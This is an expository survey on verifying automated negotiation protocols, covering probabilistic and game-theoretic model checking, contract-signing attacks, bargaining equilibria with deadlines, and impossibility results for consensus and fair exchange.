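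Requirements for such models are usually written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which replaces CTL's A and E with an operator P. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the field back to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to verify algorithms that toss coins. Their own checker, PRISM, accepts formulas like these:

- P≥0.5 [F deal] means that the probability of a deal is at least 0.5, which is true here.
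- P=? [F deal] asks for the probability itself and returns 0.6.
- P=? [F (deal ∧ price = 60)] returns 0.3.
- P=? [F≤2 deal] asks for the probability of a deal within two steps. It also returns 0.3, because only the seller can accept that early.

PRISM can also compute averages, but according to the *Property Specification* page of its manual, the expected value on reaching a target is infinite if the model might miss the target. The expected price on reaching a deal is therefore infinite here, since 40% of these negotiations fail. A modeller can instead ask for the expected price at the end of the negotiation, counting "no deal" as 0. This gives 30, and dividing by 0.6, the probability of a deal, gives an average price of 50 when a deal is reached.

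Probabilities also change what it means for a negotiation to end. Suppose there is no turn limit and nobody ever quits. The seller accepts 40 with probability 0.3 and otherwise asks for 60. The buyer accepts 60 with probability 0.5 and otherwise goes back to 40. If x is the probability of a deal once the buyer has offered 40, then x = 0.3 + 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5x), so x = 1. The parties reach a deal with probability 1, yet AF end is still false, because the model still contains the run on which they haggle forever, even though that run has probability zero. In a footnote to their bargaining study, Ballarini and colleagues treat "on every run" and "with probability 1" as equivalent, but in this example only the second holds. The probabilities are themselves assumptions about the parties' choices, and they replace the ones that the contract net and NetBill needed.

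The modeller doesn't have to put a probability on everything. In a Markov decision process some choices stay free, and PRISM reports the lowest and highest probability over all ways of making them. If the buyer's reply to 60 is free, the probability of a deal lies between 0.3 and 0.9. (Stochastic games, which the next section takes up, go further and give the parties goals.)

### Early, late and steady concessions

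The best-known application to bargaining is a study by Paolo Ballarini, Michael Fisher and Michael Wooldridge, who used PRISM to analyse alternating offers. Their parties make offers according to formulas from Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*. A buyer whose offers range from *min* to *max* and whose deadline is T offers this at time t:

offer = min + (t/T)^(1/β) × (max − min)

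The seller does the same in the other direction. The number β determines when most of the concession happens. With prices from 0 to 1,000, the buyer's offers halfway to the deadline are as follows:

| Type | β | Offer at half time |
|---|---|---|
| Late conceder ("Boulware") | 0.2 | 31 |
| Linear | 1 | 500 |
| Early conceder | 5 | 871 |

Under Faratin and colleagues' rule, a party accepts an offer that it values more than the counter-offer it was about to make. The process involves no randomness, so the deal always occurs where the two parties' offer curves cross.

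*Automated Game Analysis via Probabilistic Model Checking* (Ballarini, Fisher and Wooldridge, 2005) adds chance to the decision. A party still always accepts an offer that satisfies the rule, but it may also accept a worse one. A seller with reservation price r_s accepts a worse offer x, if it is above r_s, with probability 1 − r_s/x. The buyer's function is the mirror image, so each party is equally likely to accept an offer that is equally far from its own limit. With prices running from 10,000 to 11,000, a midpoint offer of 10,500 has only about a 4.8% chance of being accepted.

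PRISM's variables hold whole numbers, so Ballarini and colleagues replaced each curve with two straight pieces, for example a concession of 500 a turn until turn 2 and 1 a turn after that. They consider this a good approximation for extreme strategies and say that milder ones might need more pieces, though linear strategies need only one.

To get the average price, they asked PRISM for the probability of a deal at each possible price. These are the averages for linear strategies:

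| Buyer moves by | Seller moves by | Average price, minus 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 498 |
| 50 | 50 | 499 |
| 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 50 | 10 | 692 |
| 100 | 10 | 804 |

In the last row, the buyer has gone up to 900 and the seller has come down only to 910. The buyer accepts 910 because its own next offer would be 1,000. About 62% of the negotiations get this far because early acceptances are so unlikely, and most of the rest end at lower prices.

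Ballarini and colleagues conclude that a party generally does better by conceding slowly. Early conceders also do better if they switch sooner from the fast piece to the slow one. In a later version of the study, they found that a party that is reluctant to accept gets a better average price and reaches a deal slightly later.

### Three versions of one model

That later version, *Uncertain Agent Verification through Probabilistic Model-Checking* (Ballarini, Fisher and Wooldridge, 2006), has a deadline of 20 turns, whole-number prices from 1 to 1,000 and different acceptance functions. The seller accepts x with probability ((x − r_s)/(max_s − r_s))^(1/β_s), where max_s is the seller's opening price and β_s sets how easily the seller gives in.

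The 2006 paper prints the same five averages, but at least the last one can't come from its new functions. With the stated β_s = 5, the seller accepts an offer of 100 with probability 0.63. If the buyer raises its offer by 100 each turn, the average price can't exceed about 433, even if every other negotiation ends at 1,000. The 2005 functions do give 692 and 804, so the 2006 paper probably reused the earlier averages.

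A third version, *Alternating Offers Protocol*, is on the PRISM website with its full code. It returns to the 2005 acceptance functions and gives each party a deadline of 50 turns, which is about what the slowest pair in the table needs to meet in the middle with offers that move by 10. This code is a better starting point than the 2006 description for reproducing the averages.

### What the averages depend on

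For the modelled pair of strategies, the results are exact apart from numerical rounding. The checker computes a 0.6 probability of a deal in the three-turn negotiation, whereas a simulation of 10,000 such negotiations would usually come within 0.01 of the true value. These results apply only to that pair of strategies, but termination held for all pairs.

The buyer makes the first offer in every row of the table, and the small differences between the first three rows come from the slight advantage of starting. The buyer's low offer always comes up for a decision just before the seller's equally generous high one, and this advantage adds up over more turns when concessions are slow. Ballarini and colleagues instead interpret the rise from 498 to 500 as a sign that faster concessions help the seller. However, their functions treat the two parties alike, so if the seller started, the same calculation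 would give 502, 501 and 500.

The choice of price range matters far more. Ballarini and colleagues call theirs arbitrary and note that it affects the results, without showing by how much. Suppose prices run from 1,000 to 2,000 instead. The range is just as wide, but an offer 500 above the seller's limit now has a 33% chance, because the acceptance function depends on the ratio of the limit to the offer. This is what happens to a seller facing a buyer who moves by 100:

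| Price range | Seller moves by 10 | Seller moves by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 11,000 | 804 | 500 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 455 | 481 |

The averages are measured from the bottom of each range. In the lower range, conceding slowly makes the seller worse off. The buyer rarely accepts the seller's high offers, so the seller ends up accepting one of the buyer's offers in 89% of the negotiations. The PRISM page's claim that "slow is better than fast" therefore does not hold for bargaining in general, or even for these strategies in all cases.

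Ballarini and colleagues invented the probabilities to demonstrate the method. The buyer's function uses the seller's private reservation price, which they admit is unrealistic. The concession curves also need a source. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) points out that Faratin and colleagues left β for the system's builder to choose. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) instead fits curves to the offers of agents built on language models, using 100 negotiations per model. The section on deployment covers estimating a whole Markov chain from recorded runs, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does for such agents.

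If a probability is unknown, the modeller can leave it as a symbol, a method called parametric model checking. In the three-turn example, let q be the probability that the buyer accepts 60. The probability of a deal is then 0.3 + 0.6q, so if q is between 0.2 and 0.8, the probability of a deal is between 0.42 and 0.78. When the probabilities are invented, reporting a range like this is more honest than reporting a single figure. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe the method as a form of sensitivity analysis.

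### Would anyone switch strategies?

So far the strategies have been fixed, but in practice a party that keeps getting bad prices can switch to another. It has many to choose from. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, held every year since 2010, publishes the code of all its entrants, according to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026).

In *Improved EGT-based Robustness Analysis of Negotiation Strategies in Multi-agent Systems*, Song, Hao and colleagues used model checking to find out where such switching leads. They simulated every pairing of six top strategies from the 2010 to 2012 competitions and averaged the payoffs over all the competition's scenarios. This approach, called empirical game-theoretic analysis, derives the model of a game from a working description of the environment, such as a simulator, when the game is too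 complex to write down and solve (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, 2024).

Each state in the model records how many agents use each strategy, and each transition is one agent switching to the strategy that would give it the highest payoff against the others. The model contains no offers. Counting the agents instead of naming them is another use of symmetry reduction, and it makes the model far smaller.

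| Agents | States with names | States with counts | Where switching leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 21 | an endless cycle of 3 states |
| 6 | 46,656 | 462 | endless movement among 15 states |
| 10 | 60,466,176 | 3,003 | 3 agents use Gahboninho, 7 use AgentLG |
| 20 | about 3.7 × 10^15 | 53,130 | 6 use Gahboninho, 14 use AgentLG |

A deadlock is desirable in this model because it is a state in which no agent gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and here it is an empirical one because the payoffs come from simulations. With 10 or 20 agents, there is exactly one such state, and switching can lead to it from every starting point. The check with 20 agents took 84 seconds.

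With two agents there is no equilibrium, as the payoffs (on a scale from 0 to 1) show. Suppose the first agent uses AgentLG and the second uses CUHKAgent. The second gets 0.55 and could get 0.59 with IAMhaggler2011, so it switches. The first then switches to CUHKAgent, which raises its payoff from 0.79 to 0.83. The second now gets only 0.47, so it changes to AgentLG and gets 0.66. The two agents are then using the same strategies as at the start, but with their roles reversed.

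In earlier work, only the agent with the most to gain could switch. Song and colleagues let any agent switch if it benefits, which they consider more realistic. With six agents, the earlier rule finds a cycle of only four states and misses the other eleven.

The equilibrium is fragile, though. Based on the published payoffs with 10 agents, an AgentLG user who switched to CUHKAgent would lose about 0.0005 per negotiation. The checker treats those payoffs as exact, but a slightly different set of simulations could reverse a difference that small. Agents may not notice it either, and Song and colleagues suggest that a model in which agents switch with some probability might be more practical.

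We also can't infer from an equilibrium among six strategies how a seventh would perform. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* presents a new version of a very simple strategy, MiCRO, for negotiations with more than two parties. The strategy doesn't model its opponents and has no parameters to tune, yet it outperformed the competition winners of 2015, 2017 and 2018 and formed an empirical equilibrium.

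## Can the check protect a party against a self-interested opponent?

A company that sends a software buyer into a negotiation controls only that buyer. Knowing that EF deal holds doesn't help the company much, because the run that reaches a deal may depend on the seller's cooperation. A requirement on every run can be too strict, because some runs contain mistakes that the company's buyer would never make. The company wants to know whether its buyer has a strategy that guarantees a particular result whatever the seller does.

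Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express that a party is able to protect itself whatever its opponent does. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, replaces CTL's two quantifiers with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is any set of parties. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F p means that the parties in A have strategies that eventually make p true, whatever the others do. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "on at least one run" if A contains every party, because together the parties can choose the run, and "on every run" if A is empty.

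### What the buyer can enforce

The table applies ATL to the first version of the price protocol, in which both parties see every move immediately. The buyer is b and the seller is s. The label *high* is true when there is a deal above the buyer's reservation price, and *b_turn* is true when it is the buyer's turn.

| Formula | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨b⟩⟩ G ¬high | holds | Every deal is at a price that the buyer has offered or accepted, and it can refuse to do either above its limit. |
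| ⟨⟨b⟩⟩ F deal | fails | The seller can quit on turn 2. |
| ⟨⟨b, s⟩⟩ F deal | holds | The buyer can offer 40 and the seller can accept. |
| ⟨⟨b⟩⟩ F end | holds, even without a turn limit | The buyer can quit on turn 1. |
| AG ((b_turn ∧ offer) → ⟨⟨b⟩⟩ X deal) | holds | The buyer can accept the offer it is considering. |

The LTL version of the reservation-price requirement held only after the modeller restricted the parties' strategies. The ATL version needs no such restriction because it requires only that the buyer have one prudent strategy. The company still has to make sure its buyer follows it.

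The property in the fourth row helps with endless haggling. Without a turn limit, F end (the guarantee that talks eventually end) fails, but either party can still end the talks by quitting. This may be enough for a company worried about an agent getting stuck, and it holds whatever the opponent chooses. However, a party waiting for an answer loses this power if offers are binding, which was the fix for crossing messages in the version with queues.

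To check ⟨⟨b⟩⟩ F deal, the checker works backwards from the deals, as it does for CTL. It marks a state on the buyer's turn if at least one successor is marked, but a state on the seller's turn only if all successors are. In the model with 2,002 states, it starts with the 100 deals and then marks the 900 states in which the buyer is considering an offer. It never marks a state on the seller's turn, because the seller can always quit. The initial state therefore has no marked successor, and the formula fails.

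According to Alur and colleagues, checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula, as for CTL. An extension, ATL*, allows any LTL formula after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, but the checking time can then grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

### Who gets the other's signature first?

The last row of the table also holds for the seller. A seller considering an offer of 60 can accept it or walk away, and in the meantime the buyer can only wait. If the offer is signed, the seller could show it to a rival buyer to get 65.

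Contract-signing protocols are designed to prevent this. A protocol is balanced if no party ever has both the power to complete the contract and the power to cancel it. It is abuse-free if no party can prove to an outsider that it has both powers. In *Game Analysis of Abuse-Free Contract Signing* (2002), Kremer and Raskin used ATL to verify two such protocols. They found that the definition of abuse-freeness was ambiguous and proposed a stronger one. In *A Game-Based Verification of Non-Repudiation and Fair Exchange Protocols* (2003), they used Mocha, a model checker for ATL, to automatically check protocols that stop a party from later denying its part in an exchange. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used Mocha for contracts with several signers in *Game-Based Verification of Multi-Party Contract Signing Protocols*.

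The basic requirement is fair exchange (which has nothing to do with fair scheduling). A protocol is fair for party A if, whenever B has A's commitment, A can get B's commitment regardless of what B does. In ATL, this becomes:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩ G (b_has → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ F a_has)

Here *b_has* means that B has A's commitment, and *a_has* means that A has B's. If the right side were EF a_has instead, the formula could hold even if A needed B's help.

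Some protocols use chance to limit the advantage of the party that gets a signature first. Norman and Shmatikov checked three of them with PRISM in *Analysis of Probabilistic Contract Signing*. The honest party follows the protocol, while the dishonest one may also stop early and, if there is a judge, contact the judge without cause or delay the judge's messages. PRISM calculates the highest probability of reaching an unfair state under any such behaviour.

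In Rabin's protocol, a third party broadcasts a random number from 1 to N on an agreed date. Before then, the parties take turns signing messages that commit them if the number is 1, then if it is 2, and so on. Neither is ever more than one number ahead, so only one value can commit one party without the other. A check with PRISM confirmed that the risk of this is 1/N. Reducing it to one in a thousand takes up to 2,000 messages.

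The protocol by Ben-Or, Goldreich, Micali and Rivest needs a third party, the judge, only if something goes wrong. The parties exchange signed statements that the contract is valid with probability p, and they raise p until it reaches 1. If one of them stops, the other can send the judge the last message it received. After a cutoff date, the judge draws a random number between 0 and 1 and declares the contract binding on both parties if p is at least as high as that number.

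An honest party may have to wait a long time for that date, so Norman and Shmatikov also tried a version in which the judge rules immediately. It allows the following attack:

1. A sends its first message, with p = 0.1. B passes it to the judge and pretends that A has stopped.
2. The judge draws, say, 0.37 and cancels the contract. B delays this verdict on its way to A.
3. A knows nothing of the verdict and keeps negotiating. B submits each new message from A to the judge, who uses 0.37 again but doesn't remember having cancelled the contract.
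4. Once A's p reaches 0.37, the judge declares the contract binding.

The state is unfair if the judge would then accept B's evidence but not A's. This happens if the judge's number lies between the p in B's last message and the higher p in A's next one. B can make this very likely by raising its own p as little as possible. If A raises p by 10% each time and B by 1%, A's increases cover about nine-tenths of the range.

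| First p | A raises p by | B raises p by | Highest risk to A, original protocol | Highest risk to A, immediate ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 0.100 | 0.708 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.100 | 0.918 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.901 |

These figures are for a judge who draws from 1,000 equally likely values. The code is in PRISM's *Probabilistic Contract Signing Protocol*.

All the repairs that Norman and Shmatikov discuss have drawbacks. A judge who remembers every verdict would prevent the attack but would need unlimited memory. A fast channel from the judge to A would also prevent it, but on a public network the judge may have trouble finding A quickly. If the rules treat a second request to the judge as cheating, they can punish an honest party whose messages arrived late.

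The third protocol, by Even, Goldreich and Lempel, works without a judge. Each party creates pairs of secrets, and is committed once the other knows both secrets in any pair. The parties first give each other one secret from each pair, by a method that hides from the sender which one arrived. They then reveal all the secrets bit by bit. In every round, A sends a bit of each of its secrets before B sends any, so in the last round B always completes a pair first and can stop there. A is missing only one bit, which it can compute, but first it has to realise that B has gone silent. By changing the order of the bits, Norman and Shmatikov brought each party's chance of finishing first close to one half. (Without a third party, no protocol can remove the advantage completely, as the next section explains.)

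In these models only the dishonest party makes free choices. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, lets both sides choose. Chen, Forejt and colleagues describe its logic, rPATL, which combines ATL with probabilities, in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*. The query ⟨⟨b⟩⟩ Pmax=? [F deal] returns the highest probability of a deal that the buyer can guarantee. In the three-turn negotiation from the previous section, a buyer free to choose its reply could reach a deal with probability 0.9, but only because the seller's probabilities were fixed. If the seller is also a player, the query returns 0 because the seller can quit.

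### Private reservation prices

In the ATL formulas so far, a strategy may depend on everything in the state, including what a real party can't see. Suppose a seller accepts any offer that meets its reservation price and otherwise quits. For every reservation price, the buyer has a strategy that gets a deal at exactly that price, so the checker reports that the buyer can enforce a deal. But the buyer must know the price to choose the right strategy, and a real buyer would have to guess it. The guarantee against paying too much is unaffected, because it depends only on the buyer's own limit and the offers it sees.

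The modeller can instead require each party to base its moves on what it has observed. If a party also remembers all its past observations, checking becomes much harder. Alur and colleagues show that checking formulas about what a single party can enforce is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking formulas about what a team can enforce is undecidable when its members see different things. Alur and colleagues based the undecidability result on an unpublished proof by Mihalis Yannakakis, and others repeated it for years without a published proof.

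Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved that the problem is undecidable in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. In their proof, two parties try to avoid an error state while a third creates branches in the tree of possible runs, each representing part of a Turing machine's tape. A party that can't tell two branches apart has to make the same move in both, which carries information from one part of the tape to the next. The two parties can avoid the error forever if and only if the machine never halts, so deciding whether they can would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

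The question therefore remains decidable for a company with one buyer, however many sellers it faces. An example of the undecidable case is two subsidiaries that buy together but can't see each other's messages. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that some team problems are decidable, including those with hierarchical observation, where the parties can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next. The problem is also decidable if strategies may depend only on a party's current view, because a finite model has finitely many such strategies and a checker can try them all.

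### What if the seller wants to sell?

In ATL, a strategy counts as successful only if it works against every move the opponent could make, including moves that hurt the opponent. The formula ⟨⟨b⟩⟩ F deal means that the buyer has a strategy that guarantees an eventual deal. It fails because the seller might quit even after an excellent offer, although most sellers wouldn't.

Rational verification instead checks what happens if all parties pursue their own goals. In *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020) consider only runs produced by a Nash equilibrium, in which no party gains by switching strategies alone. Their tool, EVE, takes a model and an LTL goal for each party. It can determine whether an equilibrium exists, check whether an LTL formula holds on some or all equilibrium runs, and construct the equilibrium strategies.

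Suppose the buyer's goal is a deal at 50 or less, and the seller's is a deal at 40 or more. A deal at 45 would satisfy both, but there is also an equilibrium with no deal. In it, the buyer quits on turn 1, and the seller's strategy is to quit whenever it gets a turn. The buyer gains nothing by making an offer, because the seller would quit, and the seller gains nothing by changing its strategy, because it never gets a turn. F deal therefore holds on some equilibrium runs but not on all.

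The seller's strategy isn't credible, since a seller who received an offer of 45 would do better to accept it. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such strategies by requiring each party to respond in its own best interest after every possible sequence of moves. With 20 turns, every such equilibrium results in a deal at 50 or less, because the buyer can offer 45 on each of its turns and a seller who quits instead of accepting gives up its own goal.

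Gutierrez and colleagues treat Nash equilibrium as a starting point and say their method may also work for refinements such as this one. With LTL goals, even deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The problem is undecidable for more than two parties with partial information.

LTL goals are also crude for bargaining, because a buyer whose goal is "a deal at 50 or less" is as happy with 50 as with 40. In *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2018) extended PRISM-games to numerical goals for two sides. For a negotiation with a fixed number of steps, the tool works backwards from the end to find subgame-perfect equilibria and selects one with the highest total payoff. This criterion doesn't help much with choosing a price, because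 the total is often the same at every price. If the buyer will pay at most 50 and the seller will accept at least 40, a deal at price p gives the buyer 50 − p and the seller p − 40, which always adds up to 10.

If the parties prefer an early deal, the total depends on when they settle. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (Mittelmann, Murano and Perrussel, 2023) presents a logic for such preferences. Strategy Logic treats strategies as variables, so it can express Nash equilibrium, which ATL can't. In the discounted version, a formula has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. "Eventually a deal" might have the value 0.9 if the deal comes after one step and 0.81 if it comes after two.

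(Whether deployed agents play equilibrium strategies is a separate question, for example whether language models bid truthfully in auctions that reward it.)

### How one more turn changes the price

In Rubinstein's game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, with no deadline. If each round of delay multiplies the pie's value by the same discount factor δ for both players, the game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the pie and the other player accepts immediately. If δ is 0.9, the proposer gets 0.526 and the responder gets 0.474. The responder would get the same value by refusing and proposing in the next round, since 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474.

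A deadline changes this result. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2011), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, give the first proposer's share with n possible proposals as 1 − δ + δ² − …, with n terms. This equals (1 − (−δ)^n)/(1 + δ), or (1 − (−0.9)^n)/1.9 if δ is 0.9. The players find it by reasoning backwards from the deadline:

- With one proposal, the proposer takes everything, because the responder gets nothing by refusing. (Fatima and colleagues assume that a responder who is indifferent accepts.)
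- With two, the second proposer would take the whole pie, which by then is worth 0.9. The first proposer has to offer 0.9 to avoid this, and keeps 0.10.
- With three, a refusal would leave the other player with the first move in a two-proposal game, which is worth 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09. The first proposer therefore offers 0.09 and keeps 0.91.

| Possible proposals | First proposer's share, δ = 0.9 | First proposer's share, δ = 0.99 |
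|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 21 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 51 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| no deadline | 0.526 | 0.503 |

Whoever would make the last proposal has the advantage. That is the first proposer if the number of proposals allowed, n, is odd, and the other player if n is even. In the price protocol, T turns allow T − 1 proposals. Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, and δ is 0.9. The buyer, who moves first, pays about 54 with a limit of 21 turns, 42 with 22 turns and 47 with no limit.

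A modeller who adds a deadline only to keep the model finite, as Walton did, therefore changes the answer to the strategic question. The effect shrinks as the limit grows, but only slowly if the parties are patient. The limit must be at least 38 proposals to bring the share within 0.01 of its value without a deadline if δ is 0.9, and at least 390 if δ is 0.99. Software agents that exchange offers in milliseconds lose very little by waiting another round, so 0.99 is probably more realistic for them. A modeller can detect the problem by solving the model for both n and n + 1 proposals, because the share without a deadline always lies between the two results.

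These calculations assume that the parties know each other's preferences. Fatima and colleagues show that parties without this knowledge may not agree in the first round. Some worthwhile trades may not happen at all, and the next section explains why no protocol can always prevent this.

Removing the deadline doesn't guarantee Rubinstein's result in a finite model, because the model also has a finite number of prices. Suppose δ is 0.99, the players divide 100 whole units, and both expect a 70-30 split in every round, whoever proposes. The player who expects 30 refuses 29, because 30 in the next round is worth 29.7 now. The player who expects 70 refuses 69, because waiting is worth 69.3. Neither can improve on the split, so it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and so is every other split that gives each player at least 1 unit. If δ is 0.9, the 70-30 split is no longer an equilibrium, because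 the player who expects 30 would accept 29 when waiting is worth only 27.

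## Which requirements can no protocol meet?

Adding a confirmation message repaired the price protocol, which had failed when an acceptance and a withdrawal crossed. Other requirements are impossible for any protocol to meet under certain conditions. Four such impossibility results matter for bargaining.

| Obstacle | What no protocol can guarantee | True even if |
|---|---|---|
| The network can lose messages | Either both parties commit to a deal or neither does | both parties are honest and never crash |
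| Messages can take any length of time, and a party may crash | The remaining parties all reach the same decision | every message arrives and nobody cheats |
| A party may stop when it suits it | Either both parties get the other's commitment or neither does | every message arrives on time |
| Each party knows only its own reservation price | Every worthwhile trade takes place | an honest third party runs the negotiation |

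### The last message

In a story by Jim Gray, two generals on separate hilltops can win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. A buyer and a seller have the same problem if their network can lose messages and neither will commit to a deal unless the other does.

More acknowledgements don't help, because whoever sends the last one can't know whether it arrived. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that no protocol escapes this. Their argument removes the last delivered message:

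1. Suppose a protocol guarantees that the parties commit together or not at all. Take a run in which they commit after the network has delivered k messages.
2. Now let the network lose the k-th message and everything after it. The sender of that message sees exactly what it saw before, so it still commits.
3. The other party must then commit too, so k − 1 messages are enough.
4. Repeating this removes all the messages. The parties would have to commit without having heard anything from each other.

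According to *Common knowledge revisited*, the only correct protocols are those under which neither general ever attacks. They fail EF deal, as does the bargaining protocol in which each party can only quit. A protocol that allows deals cannot guarantee both termination and outcome consistency. With the confirmation message, the protocol fails termination because a lost confirmation leaves the buyer waiting forever.

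Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of common knowledge, which means that both parties know about the deal, both know that both know, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level. Shaking hands on a deal in person creates all the levels at once, which messages over an unreliable network can't do.

The usual workaround is to resend a message whenever no acknowledgement arrives before a timeout. This works if the network eventually delivers a message that a party keeps sending, and the verified claim has to include that assumption. Both parties then record the deal, though at different times, and the buyer's wait has no upper limit. If the seller gives up after a fixed number of attempts, the buyer may never receive the confirmation. If each message independently has a 10% chance of being lost, six copies of a confirmation will all be lost one time in a million.

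### Crashed or just slow?

Reliable delivery isn't enough if a party may crash. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson consider a group of programs that each start with 0 or 1. All programs that decide must choose the same value, and both values must be possible results. In a sale, the programs could belong to a buyer, a seller and a bank, with 1 meaning "deal" and 0 meaning "no deal".

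The network delivers every message exactly once, but delivery may take any length of time. The programs have no clocks and make no random choices, and one of them may stop without warning. Under these conditions, every such protocol has a run on which no program ever decides.

The proof constructs this run by keeping both results possible forever. It has two parts:

- **Some start leaves the result open.** Go from a start that leads to "no deal" to one that leads to "deal" by changing one program's value at a time. If every start fixed the result in advance, two neighbouring starts would lead to different results, although they differ in only one program's value. But that program might crash before it sends anything, and then the others couldn't tell the two starts apart.
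- **The result can stay open.** Suppose that delivering a certain message to the bank always settled the result, however long the network held it back. There would then be a point at which the message leads to "no deal" if it arrives now, but to "deal" if it arrives one step later (or the reverse). If the buyer or the seller takes that step, the order makes no difference, so it can't change the result. If the bank takes it, the bank might fall silent just before, and the others would have to decide without it. Their decision would be wrong for one of the two orders.

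The network can therefore time the delivery of each message so that the result stays undecided. The fair scheduling assumption doesn't exclude this run, because every program keeps getting turns and every message arrives. No party has to crash for this to happen, since the possibility of a crash already means that the protocol must be able to finish without any one of the parties.

Fischer and colleagues conclude that every protocol for committing a transaction has a "window of vulnerability", during which one slow or silent party can keep everyone waiting. In the price protocol with a confirmation, that window starts when the buyer sends its acceptance. Groote and Willemse expect the result to extend to negotiations like theirs if more than two parties take part and some may fail. They verified their own protocol on the assumption that neither party crashes.

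One way round is randomisation. If the programs toss coins, a protocol can guarantee termination with probability 1, though still not on every run.

Another is partial synchrony, which usually assumes that delays stay below some bound after some unknown time. A protocol designed for this never produces conflicting decisions, even while the network is slow, but it terminates only if delays eventually stay below the bound. This is safer than relying on a fixed time limit throughout. According to Schiper (2002), an algorithm that relies on a fixed limit may behave incorrectly if the limit is too short, and a long limit blocks it for longer after a crash.

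Neither method is enough for a buyer and a seller on their own. Each must be able to finish without the other, so a message that arrives too late has the same effect as a lost one, and the generals' problem returns. Consensus methods for crashes of this kind need a majority of the programs to keep running. Fischer and colleagues' protocol also needs a majority, even though it handles only the easier case in which programs crash before the start. A marketplace can meet this requirement by keeping the record of each deal on three machines.

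### Who goes first?

A party may also stop on purpose. Suppose a buyer and a seller exchange signed commitments, and each wants the other's commitment without giving its own. Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that no protocol can make this exchange fair without a trusted third party.

*Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, gives the argument. The protocol has to end, so one of the seller's messages must be the first to leave the buyer holding the seller's commitment. A distrustful seller sends that message only if it already has the buyer's commitment. The seller could therefore stop just before sending it, when it has the buyer's commitment but the buyer doesn't yet have the seller's.

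The argument assumes that a commitment is worthless until a particular message completes it. Contract-signing protocols that gradually raise the probability that the contract is binding weaken this assumption, and they reduce the advantage but don't eliminate it.

Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) prove that fair exchange is impossible even in a synchronous network, where delays have a known limit, unless there is a party that everyone trusts in advance. Being able to solve consensus isn't always enough for fair exchange either. In *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus*, Orzan and Torabi Dashti (2008) show that some failure detectors, which are services that tell a party which others seem to have crashed, make consensus possible but not fair exchange, while others do the reverse.

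The simplest way round is an arbiter that collects both commitments, checks them and passes them on. To save work, many protocols call the arbiter only if there is a dispute. It must then be able to repair a half-finished exchange, and whether it can depends on what the parties are exchanging. Pagnia and colleagues distinguish two helpful kinds of item:

- The arbiter can *generate* some items, for example by issuing a replacement for a missing signed contract. The owner of such an item should wait for the other party's item before sending it.
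- The arbiter can *revoke* others, such as some card payments. The owner of a revocable item should send it first.

The verified claim now depends on the arbiter, which must follow its own protocol, keep its records and eventually answer every request.

In a fair protocol that calls the arbiter only in disputes and lets each party avoid waiting forever, a party who waits before contacting the arbiter always gives the opponent an advantage. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) prove this in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*. In their example, a broker offers to sell shares at a fixed price and the buyer commits to the purchase. While the buyer waits for a reply, the broker looks for a customer who will sell the shares for less. If there is none, the broker tells the arbiter that the buyer never answered and cancels. A protocol can at most stop the broker from proving to outsiders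 that it can choose between completing the sale and cancelling it.

### Trades that private values prevent

Even a perfect network and an honest arbiter don't ensure that every worthwhile trade happens. A trade is worthwhile if the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) assume that these two values are independent and come from overlapping continuous ranges, and that each party knows only its own value. They also assume that nobody has to take part and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no rules have an equilibrium in which all worthwhile trades take place.

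The reason is that a party with a lot to gain can pretend to have little to gain. Suppose v and c are both uniform between 0 and 1, and all worthwhile trades take place. We can then calculate how much money it would take to remove the temptation to pretend.

- A buyer with value v would trade with probability v, because that is the chance that c is lower. It could instead behave like a buyer whose value is lower by a tiny amount ε. It would then trade almost as often, on that buyer's terms, and would gain ε more from each trade than that buyer does. To make this unattractive, the buyer's expected profit must rise with v at a rate of at least v. The profit is therefore at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers.
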